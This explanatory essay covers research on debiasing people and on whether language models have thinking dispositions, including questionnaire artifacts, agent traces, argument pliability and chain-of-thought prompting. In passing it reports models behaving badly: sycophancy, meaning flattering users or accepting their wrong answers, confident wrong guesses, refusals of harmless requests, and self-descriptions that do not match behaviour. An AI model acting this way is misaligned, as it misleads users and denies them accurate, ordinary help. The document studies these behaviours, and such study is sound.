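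In *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, a recent experiment resembling detective work, 293 people judged how likely it was that an innocent suspect was guilty. Some were told to focus on reconstructing events from the evidence, some to try to prove themselves wrong, and some to do both. None of these instructions made the judgments more accurate, even though most participants passed checks that they had followed them. This may be because a brief instruction is too weak to change how people interpret ambiguous evidence.

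When asking people to consider the opposite improves their answers, they may still not be weighing the evidence any better. According to the review *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, they may average their first answer with the alternative, or feel less certain and choose something in the middle. That helps when the first answer is too extreme, but makes a correct first answer worse.

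### Accountability to an audience

In a 1983 experiment, Philip Tetlock tested whether people think more carefully when they expect to have to explain themselves. Participants read evidence from a murder trial, and the evidence they read first had too much influence on their verdicts. This bias disappeared among those who knew from the start that they would have to justify their verdict. Telling people only after they had finished reading did not help, which suggests that accountability changed how they took in the evidence.

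Accountability can also make thinking worse. In 1999 Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the research and concluded that accountability encourages open-minded thinking only under particular conditions. Before people form an opinion, they must know that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. They should also believe that the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy and has a good reason to ask. People who know the audience's opinion tend to move towards it, and those who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they said.

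Even under good conditions, thinking more doesn't always improve judgment. In 1989 Tetlock and Richard Boettger found that people held accountable for their predictions about a person gave more weight to irrelevant details, because thinking harder made them look for meaning in everything they had read.

### More time, payment and justification

Researchers have often tried to induce reflection by making people wait before they answer. Many compared people who had to wait with people who had to hurry, so they couldn't tell whether waiting helped or hurrying hurt. Isler, Yilmaz and Dogruyol (2020), in *Activating reflective thinking with decision justification and debiasing training*, added control groups. They gave 1,748 people in the United Kingdom four verbal trick questions, such as the one about overtaking the runner in second place, and randomly assigned them to different conditions:

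- **Delay:** think for at least 20 seconds before each answer.
- **Recall:** first describe an occasion when careful reasoning led to a good outcome.
- **Justification:** explain each answer in at least one sentence.
- **Training:** first answer three questions that tend to catch people out, read why the tempting answers are wrong, and summarize the lesson.

One training question asked how many of each animal Moses took on the ark. The answer is none, because it was Noah's ark.

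Isler and colleagues found that people who justified their answers did better by 0.40 standard deviations (Cohen's d) than people who first did a neutral writing task, and people who had training did better by 0.45. Combining justification and training gave an effect of 0.47, which was not significantly better than either alone. Delay and recall had effects of no more than 0.04.

People with training took about 82 seconds to answer the four questions, compared with 77 for the neutral group and 250 for those who had to justify their answers. Training therefore seems to have helped people notice what was wrong without making them think much longer. It may also have been practice for the test, as Isler and colleagues acknowledge, because the question about Moses rewards careful reading much as the test questions do.

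The delay condition was not a fair test, because people could answer early and 45 percent did so at least once. The same researchers ran a follow-up with 3,667 people, in which people had to wait before answering. They answered the three original CRT problems, the problem about roses and a version of the Linda problem. The table shows some of the results.

| Condition | Average score out of 5 | d compared with controls |
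|---|---|---|
| Full training | 3.2 | 0.58 |
| Short training without explanations | 2.7 | 0.31 |
| Justifying each answer | 2.5 | 0.19 |
| 20 pence for each correct answer | 2.5 | 0.18 |
| Recalling a success of careful reasoning | 2.3 | 0.06 |
| Compulsory 20-second wait | 2.3 | 0.02 |
| Instruction to rely on reason | 2.3 | 0.01 |
| Controls | 2.2 | – |
| Memorizing a complex dot pattern | 1.9 | −0.23 |
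| Five-second time limit | 1.5 | −0.46 |
| Instruction to rely on emotion | 1.4 | −0.53 |

Making people think less carefully is much easier than making them think more carefully, so the differences that earlier researchers found between hurried and delayed answers were probably due mostly to hurrying. An experiment published in 2025 has the same problem. People told to deliberate made more rational choices than people told to rely on intuition, but no group was given neither instruction, so we can't tell how much deliberation helped.

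Of the studies here, the follow-up also comes closest to testing a one-line instruction. People who had to wait saw a reminder to consider their answer carefully, but did no better than the controls. Payment helped a little, so some people could have tried harder, but training helped much more. This suggests that people mainly failed to notice that a tempting answer might be wrong, as most pupils did with Perkins and Tishman's stories. However, trained people also saw a reminder with every question to reconsider their first answer, and 20 pence is a small incentive.

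Justifying answers had less than half the effect it had in the first experiment, perhaps because explaining an answer exposes a misreading more easily than a mistake in arithmetic. People's own reports were a poor guide to what worked, since those told to rely on reason said they had reasoned more but their scores did not improve.

A recent experiment on cause and effect also suggests that practical constraints can matter more than advice. In *Reducing the causal illusion*, participants judged whether a treatment worked by choosing when to give it and seeing what happened. They needed to see outcomes both with and without the treatment. Telling them why this comparison matters led them to choose a more balanced mix of cases, but the instruction explained only about 4 percent of the variance in how often participants gave the treatment. The size of their budget explained about 16 percent.

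### Hard-to-read type and pictures of thinkers

Some psychologists hoped that much subtler cues would be enough. In 2007 Adam Alter and colleagues gave 40 Princeton students the three CRT problems in either clear type or small, pale grey italics. They reasoned that hard-to-read type would make students feel less sure of their first answers and prompt them to check them. Of the students who read the clear type, 90 percent got at least one problem wrong, compared with 35 percent of those who read the grey italics.

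In 2015 Andrew Meyer, Shane Frederick and many other researchers combined that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, for a total of more than 7,000 people. Hard-to-read type had no effect on how many problems people solved. It slowed them down slightly, but didn't help at any level of ability or in any of the settings the researchers examined. The original result was most likely due to chance, since each group had only about 20 students.

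In one of their 2012 experiments, Will Gervais and Ara Norenzayan showed 57 Canadian students a photograph of either Rodin's *The Thinker* or an ancient statue of a discus thrower, then asked them to rate their belief in God from 0 to 100. Those who saw *The Thinker* averaged about 41, compared with about 62 for the others. Gervais and Norenzayan concluded that seeing *The Thinker* had prompted analytic thinking and that this had weakened religious belief.

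Sanchez and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2017 with 941 people at several sites. The difference was only 0.07 standard deviations, and in the opposite direction. We can't tell from this result alone whether the picture failed to make people think analytically or whether analytic thinking doesn't reduce belief in the short term. But Isler and colleagues list other large studies in which pictures of *The Thinker* and word puzzles containing words such as "rational" failed to make people more reflective, so the picture probably didn't make people think analytically here either.

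One study reported that a brief mindfulness exercise greatly improved performance on a range of bias tasks. Thiedmann, Dejardin and colleagues found no improvement in two larger preregistered studies, reported in *Brief Online Socio-Cognitive Mindfulness Interventions Neither Improve Socio-Cognitive Mindfulness nor Cognitive Biases*.

### Training that lasts

A single training session can reduce some biases for months. In 2015 Carey Morewedge and colleagues had people either play a computer game or watch a video about several biases. The game let people make biased decisions, then gave them personal feedback and practice. It reduced bias by at least 32 percent immediately and at least 24 percent two months or more later. The video reduced it by about 19 percent both times. These are good results for a session of about an hour, but the tests covered the same biases the training had explained.

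Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge tested whether such training carries over to a decision that is not presented as a test of bias. In their study, 290 graduate students played the game and solved a business case for one of their courses, without knowing that the two were connected. The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Because of scheduling, some students played the game before the case and others after it. Those who played it first were less likely to choose the inferior option that confirmed the initial hypothesis.

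This is probably the best evidence that training can transfer, because the case looked nothing like the game and came without a reminder. But it was a single decision, and it tested a bias that the game had covered. It is also less certain that the two groups were otherwise alike, because they were formed by scheduling rather than deliberate random assignment.

Training also helped in the forecasting tournaments that Mellers and Tetlock ran, each of which lasted most of a year. Some volunteers were randomly assigned to a training module that took less than an hour and covered topics such as base rates and averaging estimates. Their forecasts were about 6 to 11 percent more accurate than those of untrained volunteers. The module had prepared them for forecasting, though not for the specific questions in the tournaments.

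Longer courses can improve how people argue about unfamiliar issues. Perkins and colleagues taught 37 high-school pupils a 16-lesson course that included practice in arguing against their own position. Arguments for the other side rose from 1.2 to 2.3 per issue, and classes with different average intelligence scores gained about equally. After two semesters of debate classes, pupils argued their own side better but still gave 0.5 arguments per issue for the other side. First-year law students showed no significant gain in arguments for the other side either. The 16-lesson course improved the specific habit it taught, but Perkins retested pupils only at the end of the course, in the same format as before.

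Critical-thinking courses have a modest average effect, which a meta-analysis of 117 studies with 20,698 participants estimated at 0.34 standard deviations. The results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.61. If they followed a bell curve, nearly three in ten would be zero or negative.

In *Critical Thinking*, Willingham (2008) argues that critical thinking is not a set of skills that people can use in any context. He writes that even three-year-olds can think critically, and that even trained scientists can fail to. If he is right, a course on evaluating medical studies may do little to help someone evaluate a pension, because people also need to know what to look for in each subject.

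There is even less evidence about training open-minded thinking itself. Around the time his rationality test came out, Stanovich told the John Templeton Foundation in an interview that how far people can be trained in it was "unknown and uninvestigated". He suggested that it might be more like a heritable personality trait, though he added that training can affect heritable traits too. Baron and Gürçay-Morris found that training can raise AOT scores, but higher scores don't show that people have become more open-minded about their own convictions.

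Explicit instructions and training therefore work better than subtle cues, but people improve mostly at what they were told or trained to do. The business case experiment is one of the few to test whether people use their training when nothing reminds them to.

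## Whether language models have thinking dispositions

Language models, like people, often fail to do things they could easily do. For example, a model may find the flaw in an argument when a user asks it to look for one, but repeat the flawed argument when the user asks only for a summary. Researchers distinguish a model's capabilities, which are what it can do, from its propensities, which are what it tends to do. Models clearly differ in some propensities, such as how often they guess when they don't know an answer. There is much less evidence that any model has a general tendency to check its answers or look for contrary evidence.

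### What would count as a disposition

The requirements for a thinking disposition in people suggest four tests for a model's propensity:

1. **Rewording:** it survives changes that shouldn't matter, such as a new phrasing or a different order of answer options.
2. **Generality:** it appears in tasks that share only the epistemic demand. A model that tends to look for contrary evidence should do so whether it is diagnosing a faulty program, comparing pension plans or dating a manuscript.
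3. **Prediction:** it helps to predict performance among models of equal capability.
4. **Behaviour:** it shows in what the model does, as well as in its answers to questions about itself.

A propensity that showed only in behaviour would still be worth calling a disposition. One that showed only in self-description would not.

None of these tests requires a model to enjoy thinking or want anything. Enjoyment is part of the definition of need for cognition, so it is unclear what a high need for cognition would mean for a model. But checking a first answer is a pattern of behaviour, and Perkins, Jay and Tishman allowed that even people's inclination to think carefully could come from habit or policy instead of motivation.

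### Models' answers to questionnaires

The easiest way to look for dispositions in a model is to give it the questionnaires that psychologists give people. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* with models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek v2.5. The more advanced models generally scored as more reflective than the average person on a group of measures that included an actively open-minded thinking (AOT) scale and the Cognitive Reflection Test. On the need for cognition scale, DeepSeek and two of the Qwen models scored slightly above people, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored below them.

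Other answers in the same study are a reason for caution. On one questionnaire, every model except GPT-4 scored as more inclined than people to rely on intuition, but on another, about decision-making styles, most models scored as less intuitive than people. Zhou and colleagues also warn that the models' training data may have included these questionnaires, in which case a high score could reflect descriptions of good thinking in that data.

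A further problem is that a model may favour one end of the rating scale whatever the item says. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, measured this by comparing items with opposite meanings, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". On a scale from 1 to 5, let F be a model's average rating for items of the first kind and R its average for items of the second. An anxious respondent should have a high F and a low R, while a respondent who agrees with everything will have a high F and a high R. The two influences can therefore be separated:

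trait = 3 + (F − R) / 2

response bias = (F + R) / 2 − 3

Suppose F is 4.2 and R is 3.8. The trait score is 3.2, close to the midpoint, and the response bias is one point. A researcher who used only the worry items would conclude that the model was very anxious (4.2), while one who used only the reverse-scored calm items would conclude that it was calm (2.2).

Among 20,993 people, the correlation between F and R ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 depending on the personality trait, as it should if people respond to what the items mean. Among 56 language models the correlation was positive, from 0.61 to 0.81, so models that agreed more with a statement also tended to agree more with its opposite. Meyer and colleagues calculate that response bias accounts for 81 to 90 percent of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16 percent among people. The bias was smaller but still present in the ten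 proprietary models, which were the most capable.

Tasks that measure choices have the same weakness. If option B is always the riskier gamble, a model that favours the label B will appear to like risk. Across 29 questionnaires and tasks, models seemed highly consistent when the same answer always indicated more of a trait, and their consistency fell to around zero when half of the items were reversed. Apparent traits therefore mostly failed the rewording test in this study, but models may still have dispositions that questions about parties and worries don't detect.

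### Self-description and behaviour

Steady answers would not be enough either, because the model may not act in line with them. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared six open models before and after post-training, the training a model gets after it learns to predict text. Post-training made the models' answers to personality questions vary about 40 percent less when the researchers repeated the questions under different settings.

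Han and colleagues then gave 12 post-trained models tasks that measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to side with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. In the sycophancy task, the model chose between two actions in a moral dilemma, then saw the dilemma again along with a user's opposite opinion. The honesty task compared the model's confidence in its factual answers with their accuracy, and included some questions about things that don't exist.

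Only about 24 percent of the links between a self-reported trait and a behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent matched the direction found in people, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Instructing a model to be agreeable greatly raised its self-rated agreeableness but hardly changed its sycophancy.

The largest models matched people somewhat better, but only one of them, Qwen3-235B, was clearly above chance, with 82 percent of its links running in the same direction as in people. The comparison is also imperfect because these links come from repeated runs of the same model, whereas the human findings come from comparing different people.

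Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items for language models rather than using human questionnaires. The items cover things the models do, such as refusing harmless requests, adding disclaimers and hedging. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. Their answers fell into five groups, including guardedness and verbosity, and were highly consistent within each group (Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93).

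The models also answered 20 ordinary requests, five times each, and 151 people rated a sample of the responses for the same five qualities. The models' self-descriptions correlated with these ratings at an average of only 0.09 across the five qualities. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's self-description placed it among the least guarded models, but people rated its responses as slightly more guarded than average. Unreliable ratings can't fully explain the weak correlation, because people's ratings agreed moderately well (0.51) with independent ratings by three other language models.

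Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, though even this is uncertain with 25 models. In the questionnaire, Contreras also asked about the same tendencies through both direct statements and short scenarios, and the models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated.

People's AOT scores predict how well they reason, usually even after researchers control for ability, although Baron and Gürçay-Morris found that people's answers to AOT questionnaires are an imperfect guide to their behaviour too. Nobody has shown that a model's answers to such a scale predict how well it reasons, so a high score is not evidence that the model thinks open-mindedly.

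### Guessing when the answer is unknown

Behaviour is more informative. In autumn 2026 Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, reported what leading models do on factual questions that they don't answer correctly. The share of these questions on which a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer ranged from 4 percent to 59 percent. Differences in knowledge alone are unlikely to explain such a wide range.

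The rate leaves out correct answers, so a model doesn't get a better score just for knowing more. But the rate still mixes a propensity with an ability. The table shows three imaginary models that would each get 600 of 1,000 questions right if they had to answer every one.

| Imaginary model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 600 | 240 | 160 | 60% |
| Cautious | 480 | 20 | 500 | 4% |
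| Discerning | 590 | 16 | 394 | 4% |

The bold and cautious models could be equally good at identifying doubtful answers and differ only in propensity, meaning how doubtful an answer has to be before they decline to give it. The discerning model differs from the cautious one largely in ability. Both have the same guessing rate, but the discerning model withholds only 10 correct answers instead of 120 because it is better at identifying which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Researchers therefore need to know how many correct answers a model withholds before they can treat a low guessing rate as caution.

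Two smaller complications are that models that know more are left with harder questions, on which recognizing ignorance may be easier or more difficult, and that the firm ran some models at higher effort settings than others. A single test of factual recall also can't show that a disposition is general, since a model that declines to name an obscure author may still accept the first plausible explanation for a fall in sales.

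### Prediction beyond capability

Human studies ask whether a disposition improves a prediction that already includes ability. The nearest equivalent for models is by Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. They start from the idea that a propensity, unlike a capability, can be too strong as well as too weak. A model that answers too readily will invent an answer when a text doesn't contain one, while a model that is too hesitant will decline when the text does. Their formula for the probability of success on a question is

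P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)),

where θ is the strength of the model's propensity, and l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the question. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) rises smoothly from 0 to 1, a sets how steeply it does so, and A makes the highest probability equal to 1. Success is most likely in the middle of the range and falls to roughly one half at either limit. If the upper limit is infinitely high, the formula becomes a standard model of ability, in which more is never worse.

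Romero-Alvarado and colleagues applied this to four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and a readiness to make claims about things one doesn't know. The last is closest to a thinking disposition. They first estimated each model's propensities from easy multiple-choice questions, so that failures would not simply reflect a lack of ability. Instructions pushed models from −3 to +3 on the scale used, but without them the models' readiness to make such claims ranged only from about −0.7 to 0.6. Most models followed the instructions closely, so a sentence or two in a prompt could make far more difference than the choice of model.

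They then tested prediction on 360 questions about short texts, half of which the text did not answer:

1. A language model rated how much each question demanded of 18 capabilities, and what range of each propensity suited it.
2. The researchers ran each model with instructions to be hesitant, neutral or overconfident.
3. For each model and instruction, they trained a statistical program to predict which questions the model would get right, using either the capability ratings alone or the propensity ratings as well.

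They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a question the model got right had a higher predicted probability of success than one it got wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. With neutral instructions, adding the ratings for overreaching raised the average score from 0.673 to 0.689. The gains were similar with the other instructions.

In a second test, 12 models took six existing exams and reasoning tests, none designed to measure a propensity. Propensity ratings improved predictions by 0.019 when the prediction program had not seen any questions from that exam, with gains for 10 of the 12 models. The ratings did not significantly improve predictions when the program had seen questions from the same exams.

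As in the human studies, adding propensities improves prediction only slightly. But the human studies add a person's score on a disposition, whereas this study adds features of the question, and the program learns separately for each model which features matter. The study therefore shows that some questions are hard for reasons the 18 capability ratings miss, but not that models with a stronger disposition do better than equally capable models with a weaker one.

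Westfall and Yarkoni's warning about imperfect controls also applies here. If the capability ratings are noisy, the propensity ratings may improve the prediction partly because they reflect difficulty that the capability ratings missed.

A model has the same underlying capability under all three instructions, so the design lets researchers change a propensity while holding capability almost fixed, which human studies cannot do. But a propensity that exists only while an instruction is present is an effect of the situation, like the improvement in people who have just read a reminder to consider the opposite.

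### Habits in agents' working records

Models that work as agents carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser, and they leave a record of every step. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for traits in such records, without asking the models about themselves. They collected 345,667 records and analysed a sample of 27,803, which covered 80 models, 12 kinds of task and 50 harnesses (the programs that connect a model to its tools).

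Zhao and colleagues measured 318 features, such as how often a model stated a plan or used the word "never", and adjusted them for the task and harness. A feature counted as a trait only if it met three conditions:

- **Stability:** two halves of a model's records on the same kind of task gave similar results, with a reliability of at least 0.7.
- **Consistency:** models that scored high on one kind of task also tended to score high on others, with an average correlation of at least 0.3.
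- **Differences between models:** at least 10 percent of the variance was between models instead of between runs of the same model.

Of the 318 features, 179 were stable, 118 of those were also consistent across tasks, and 79 met all three conditions. This is good evidence that models have some general habits. A correlation of 0.3 between kinds of task is higher than the averages that Hartshorne and May or Newcomb found for children, although those researchers didn't discard behaviours that fell below a threshold.

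Most of the 79 features concern wording. The features fell into six groups, four of which describe style, such as using full sentences or all-or-nothing words. The other two groups are closer to thinking dispositions. Planful models state what they will do next at almost every step, and deliberate models analyse what they have just seen before they act.

Planfulness correlated with success on the tasks at 0.38, but deliberation did not (0.06). The correlation for planfulness does not control for capability, and newer models were both more planful (a correlation of 0.42 with release date) and, presumably, more capable. Suppose release date correlated with success at 0.60. Controlling for it would reduce the correlation between planfulness and success to

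(0.38 − 0.42 × 0.60) / √((1 − 0.42²) × (1 − 0.60²)) ≈ 0.18,

which is hard to tell from zero with 80 models. Release date is also only a rough stand-in for capability, so a better control could reduce the correlation further.

Another limit is that the records contain only visible text, so a model that plans in reasoning its developer keeps hidden will appear to plan less than it does. A model can also state an analysis without testing it. The first shop manager could have written a paragraph of analysis at every step and still never looked up the other branches.

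### Open-mindedness or pliability

A test of open-mindedness has to show how a model treats arguments. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) had nine models choose between two positions on disputed issues such as school uniforms. The models saw either no arguments, arguments for one side only, three arguments for one side and one for the other, or equal numbers for both sides. The arguments came from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website. Five models answered questions on all 107 issues, and the other four on the ten issues that divided the first five most.

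Arguments often had large effects on the models' positions. Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues, but it favoured removal every time when given only arguments for it, and opposed removal 97 percent of the time when given only arguments against. Llama 3.1 405B always opposed the Affordable Care Act, an American health insurance law, when given only arguments against it. Adding a single argument for the law reduced that to 7 percent of the time.

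Triedman and Shmatikov score a model's open-mindedness from 0 to 100 based on changes in its answers. A change counts only if the model's most common answer flips, and flips in response to balanced arguments count most. On the ten most disputed issues, scores ranged from 5.7 for Grok 3 mini to 10.6 for Grok 3.

This score does not measure actively open-minded thinking. A model scores high if it goes from undecided to unanimous after reading one-sided arguments, but by Baron's standard that is poor thinking, because the model makes no allowance for the missing side. Triedman and Shmatikov say the score measures susceptibility to manipulation, and they don't claim that a higher score is better.

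The models may also have interpreted the task differently. When a user supplies several documents and then asks for a position, it is reasonable to base the answer on them. Claude Opus 4 often refused to take a position on political issues when given no arguments, but stopped refusing when given some, even balanced ones.

Researchers could design a better test by adapting the method of Cacioppo, Petty and Morris, who gave students either strong or weak arguments for the same proposal. An open-minded model should change its position more in response to strong arguments than weak ones, whichever side they support, while a pliable model would change its position about equally for both. Researchers could also give a model one side's arguments and a search tool, and record whether it searches for the other side's arguments before answering.

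### Imagined situations and internal features

Psychologists have long argued about how far people's traits carry over from one situation to another, and some researchers have begun to ask the same about models. In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) told models to imagine one of 12 situations, such as being in a bar or having just lost a job, and then gave them a personality questionnaire. When told to imagine a divorce, GPT-4o-mini scored about 10 points lower on extraversion and about 12 points higher on neuroticism, on scales that go up to 60.

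The surrounding software also mattered. In settings such as a home or a restaurant, GPT-4o-mini's conscientiousness score typically fell by about 2 points. When the same model ran inside AutoGen, a program for building agents, the score fell by nearly 20 points in several settings. People who choose a model for its character may therefore get a different character once they build the model into a product.

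These shifts are weak evidence about thinking dispositions. A model that gives more anxious answers after reading that it is divorced may just be playing the part well. Yu and colleagues also measured how far average scores moved, not whether models kept their rank order. They did test whether the imagined situations affected one model's reasoning, but they report in the main text that stressful situations tended to worsen it and in their summary of the finding that such situations improved it.

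Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, looked for traits inside a model with 8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each of five personality traits, they found a feature that responded differently to descriptions of opposite behaviour in the same situation. They then strengthened or weakened each feature while the model advised users in a wide range of other situations.

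Strengthening the feature for extraversion raised the share of extraverted choices from 45 to 66 percent, and weakening it lowered the share to 40 percent. The feature for neuroticism also had a clear effect. So a single internal feature can influence choices in many situations, as one would expect if the model had something like a trait.

Openness, the trait most relevant to thinking, barely changed. The model made the open choice 54 percent of the time with the feature strengthened, and 52 percent of the time with it weakened or left unchanged. The effects on the other traits show only that researchers can push the model in a given direction. They don't show that the same features explain how the model normally behaves or why it differs from other models, because Zhang and colleagues chose the features partly for their effect on the model's responses and studied only one model.

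### One kind of sycophancy or several

Sycophancy is a useful test case because it looks like a general failing. A model that accepts a user's wrong answer seems likely to flatter the user too. If both behaviors come from one tendency to please, training against one should also reduce the other.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* that models represent sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and sycophantic praise separately. They used simple arithmetic and factual questions that the model had been shown to answer correctly. Agreeing with a user who claims that 18 − 12 is 5 is sycophantic agreement, while agreeing with a user who says 6 is genuine agreement. Telling the user how brilliant they are is sycophantic praise, whether the user's answer is right or wrong.

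For each behaviour, the researchers averaged the model's internal activity when the behaviour was present and when it was absent, and took the difference between the two averages as the behaviour's direction. They compared directions by their cosine, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. Early in the model's processing, sycophantic and genuine agreement had almost the same direction, with a cosine of about 0.99. By a later stage the cosine had fallen to 0.07, although it then rose somewhat. The direction for praise was distinct from both throughout.

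The researchers then added each direction to the model's activity, or subtracted it, as the model answered. Each change strongly affected its target behaviour and had little effect on the other two. The results were similar in other models. An intervention that stops a model from accepting wrong answers may therefore do little to reduce its flattery.

In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) divided sycophancy by its apparent purpose. They instructed the model Gemma-2 to agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict, in 948 situations. The replies were so alike that another model could identify the instruction from the text only 58 percent of the time. But from the middle of Gemma-2's processing onward, the three could be told apart perfectly by its internal activity.

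This is weaker evidence for separate kinds of sycophancy than it seems, since the model received three different instructions and its activity would probably reflect them. The three kinds could also be told apart with 97 percent accuracy when only the situation created the pressure to agree, but those situations differed too. Jain and colleagues found that all three shared a large component, which suggests some general tendency to accommodate the user.

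Separate mechanisms inside one model do not rule out a general trait across models. Checking sums and reading contracts carefully probably use different skills, but the same people may tend to do both. To find out whether sycophancy is such a trait, researchers would have to measure agreement and flattery in many models and see whether models that do more of one also do more of the other. Vennemeyer and colleagues did not set out to test this.

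### General traits or separate habits

One reading of this evidence is that models have dispositions, but researchers have mostly measured them badly. The agent records support this best, because some habits recur across quite different tasks even after researchers adjust for the software. Leading models also differ greatly in how often they guess. On this reading, the failure of the questionnaires shows only that questionnaires are a poor way to measure models' dispositions.

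The other reading is that a model has many separate habits, each tied to a kind of request. Imagined situations and short instructions easily change what a model does, one form of sycophancy can change without another changing, and much of the apparent consistency in models' questionnaire answers comes from response bias.

Models do seem to have general habits of style and procedure, such as stating a plan. For the habits that matter most to rational performance, such as looking for contrary evidence or questioning a first answer, it is safer for now to assume separate habits rather than a general disposition, because none of these studies followed such a habit across otherwise unrelated tasks and then tested whether it improved performance among equally capable models.

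Researchers who try to do so will have few models to compare. Even with 25 unrelated models, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be statistically significant, and among people of equal ability the link between dispositions and reasoning is usually weaker than that. Models from one developer are also not independent, since they often share training data and methods. Suppose 80 models come from 16 families of five, and models in the same family correlate at 0.7 on both of the measures that researchers want to compare. As evidence about the link between those measures, the 80 models are worth only about

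80 / (1 + 4 × 0.7 × 0.7) ≈ 27

unrelated ones. A correlation of 0.38, like the one between planfulness and success, would then be on the border of statistical significance.

Researchers can test one model thousands of times without it getting tired or remembering earlier problems, which they can't do with a person. They can therefore measure very precisely how consistently the model keeps a habit when the wording, subject and order change. To learn whether the habit improves performance, they could compare versions of the model that differ only in a small part of their post-training. Capability would vary much less between those versions than between models from different developers.

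## Step-by-step prompts and longer reasoning in language models

Asking a language model to reason step by step used to improve its answers greatly, mainly in mathematics and logic. Many current models write out steps without being asked, so the request now adds little. Longer reasoning helps with calculation, but a recent experiment found that it did not reliably reduce biases such as anchoring.

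### How written steps change the computation

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes everything written so far, including its own words, through a fixed number of stages. A model that answers immediately has to find the answer in a single pass. If it writes out steps first, it runs another pass for each token, and each step becomes input to the next.

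When a language model answers a question q directly, its answer a comes from the probabilities P(a | q). If it writes out steps first, it produces text z from P(z | q), then an answer from P(a | q, z). The correct answer becomes much more likely if the steps are good and less likely if they are bad.

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got models to write out steps by showing them examples solved step by step. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The model then had to work out how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the example gave only Roger's total, 11, the model answered 27. When the example also explained that 2 cans of 3 make 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11, the model reached the correct answer by writing that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9.

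The content and position of the steps both mattered. Models that wrote a row of dots before answering did about as well as models that answered directly, even though the dots gave them extra computation. Writing the reasoning after the answer didn't help either.

Only very large models benefited from step-by-step prompts at the time. Smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical steps and often did worse than when they answered directly. This may be because errors accumulate over several steps. If a problem takes five steps and each is right 95 percent of the time, all five will be right about 77 percent of the time. At 70 percent per step, that falls to 17 percent.

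Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, replaced the examples with one sentence, "Let's think step by step". They then fed the model's reasoning back to it, followed by "Therefore, the answer is". Adding the sentence raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 from 17.7 to 78.7 percent on one set of arithmetic problems, and from 10.4 to 40.7 percent on GSM8K, a harder set of school word problems. It did not help with common-sense questions.

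These gains resemble those of Perkins's pupils, who gave many more opposing arguments once an investigator asked for them. But a person can work through a short sum silently, while these models had to write down intermediate results to use them in later steps. The sentence therefore both prompted the models to reason and got them to write down the results they needed, so the size of the gain doesn't measure how weak their disposition to reason had been.

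### Gains mostly in mathematics and logic

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. Step-by-step prompts raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with step-by-step prompts and 56.1 without them.

The researchers also tested 14 models themselves. On a broad exam called MMLU, as much as 95 percent of the improvement from writing out steps came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the model's response. The steps mainly helped models carry out calculations, which a separate equation-solving program did better. This gives little reason to expect steps to help with a judgment that involves no calculation, such as whether a source is trustworthy.

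### Problems with a tempting wrong answer

In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) gave ten OpenAI models 150 new problems modelled on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT). They also gave problems to 455 people.

The smallest models rarely gave the tempting answer, because they mostly failed to understand the question. Tempting answers became more common as models grew, reaching 70 to 90 percent in the largest versions of GPT-3, but largely disappeared in ChatGPT. The table shows the results as percentages, and its last two columns use Campitelli and Gerrans's formula, where τ is the probability of avoiding the tempting answer and μ is the probability of then being correct.

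| Respondent | Correct | Tempting answer | Other error | τ | μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5 | 80 | 15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| The same model, told to use algebra | 28 | 29 | 43 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| People | 38 | 55 | 7 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59 | 15 | 26 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96 | 0 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

When instructed to use algebra, GPT-3 was much more likely to avoid the tempting answer, but it still usually got the problem wrong. People fell for the tempting answer more often than GPT-3 did with the instruction, but they usually solved the problem when they avoided it. The smallest models avoided the tempting answer because they didn't understand the problem, so avoiding it is not by itself a sign of reflection.

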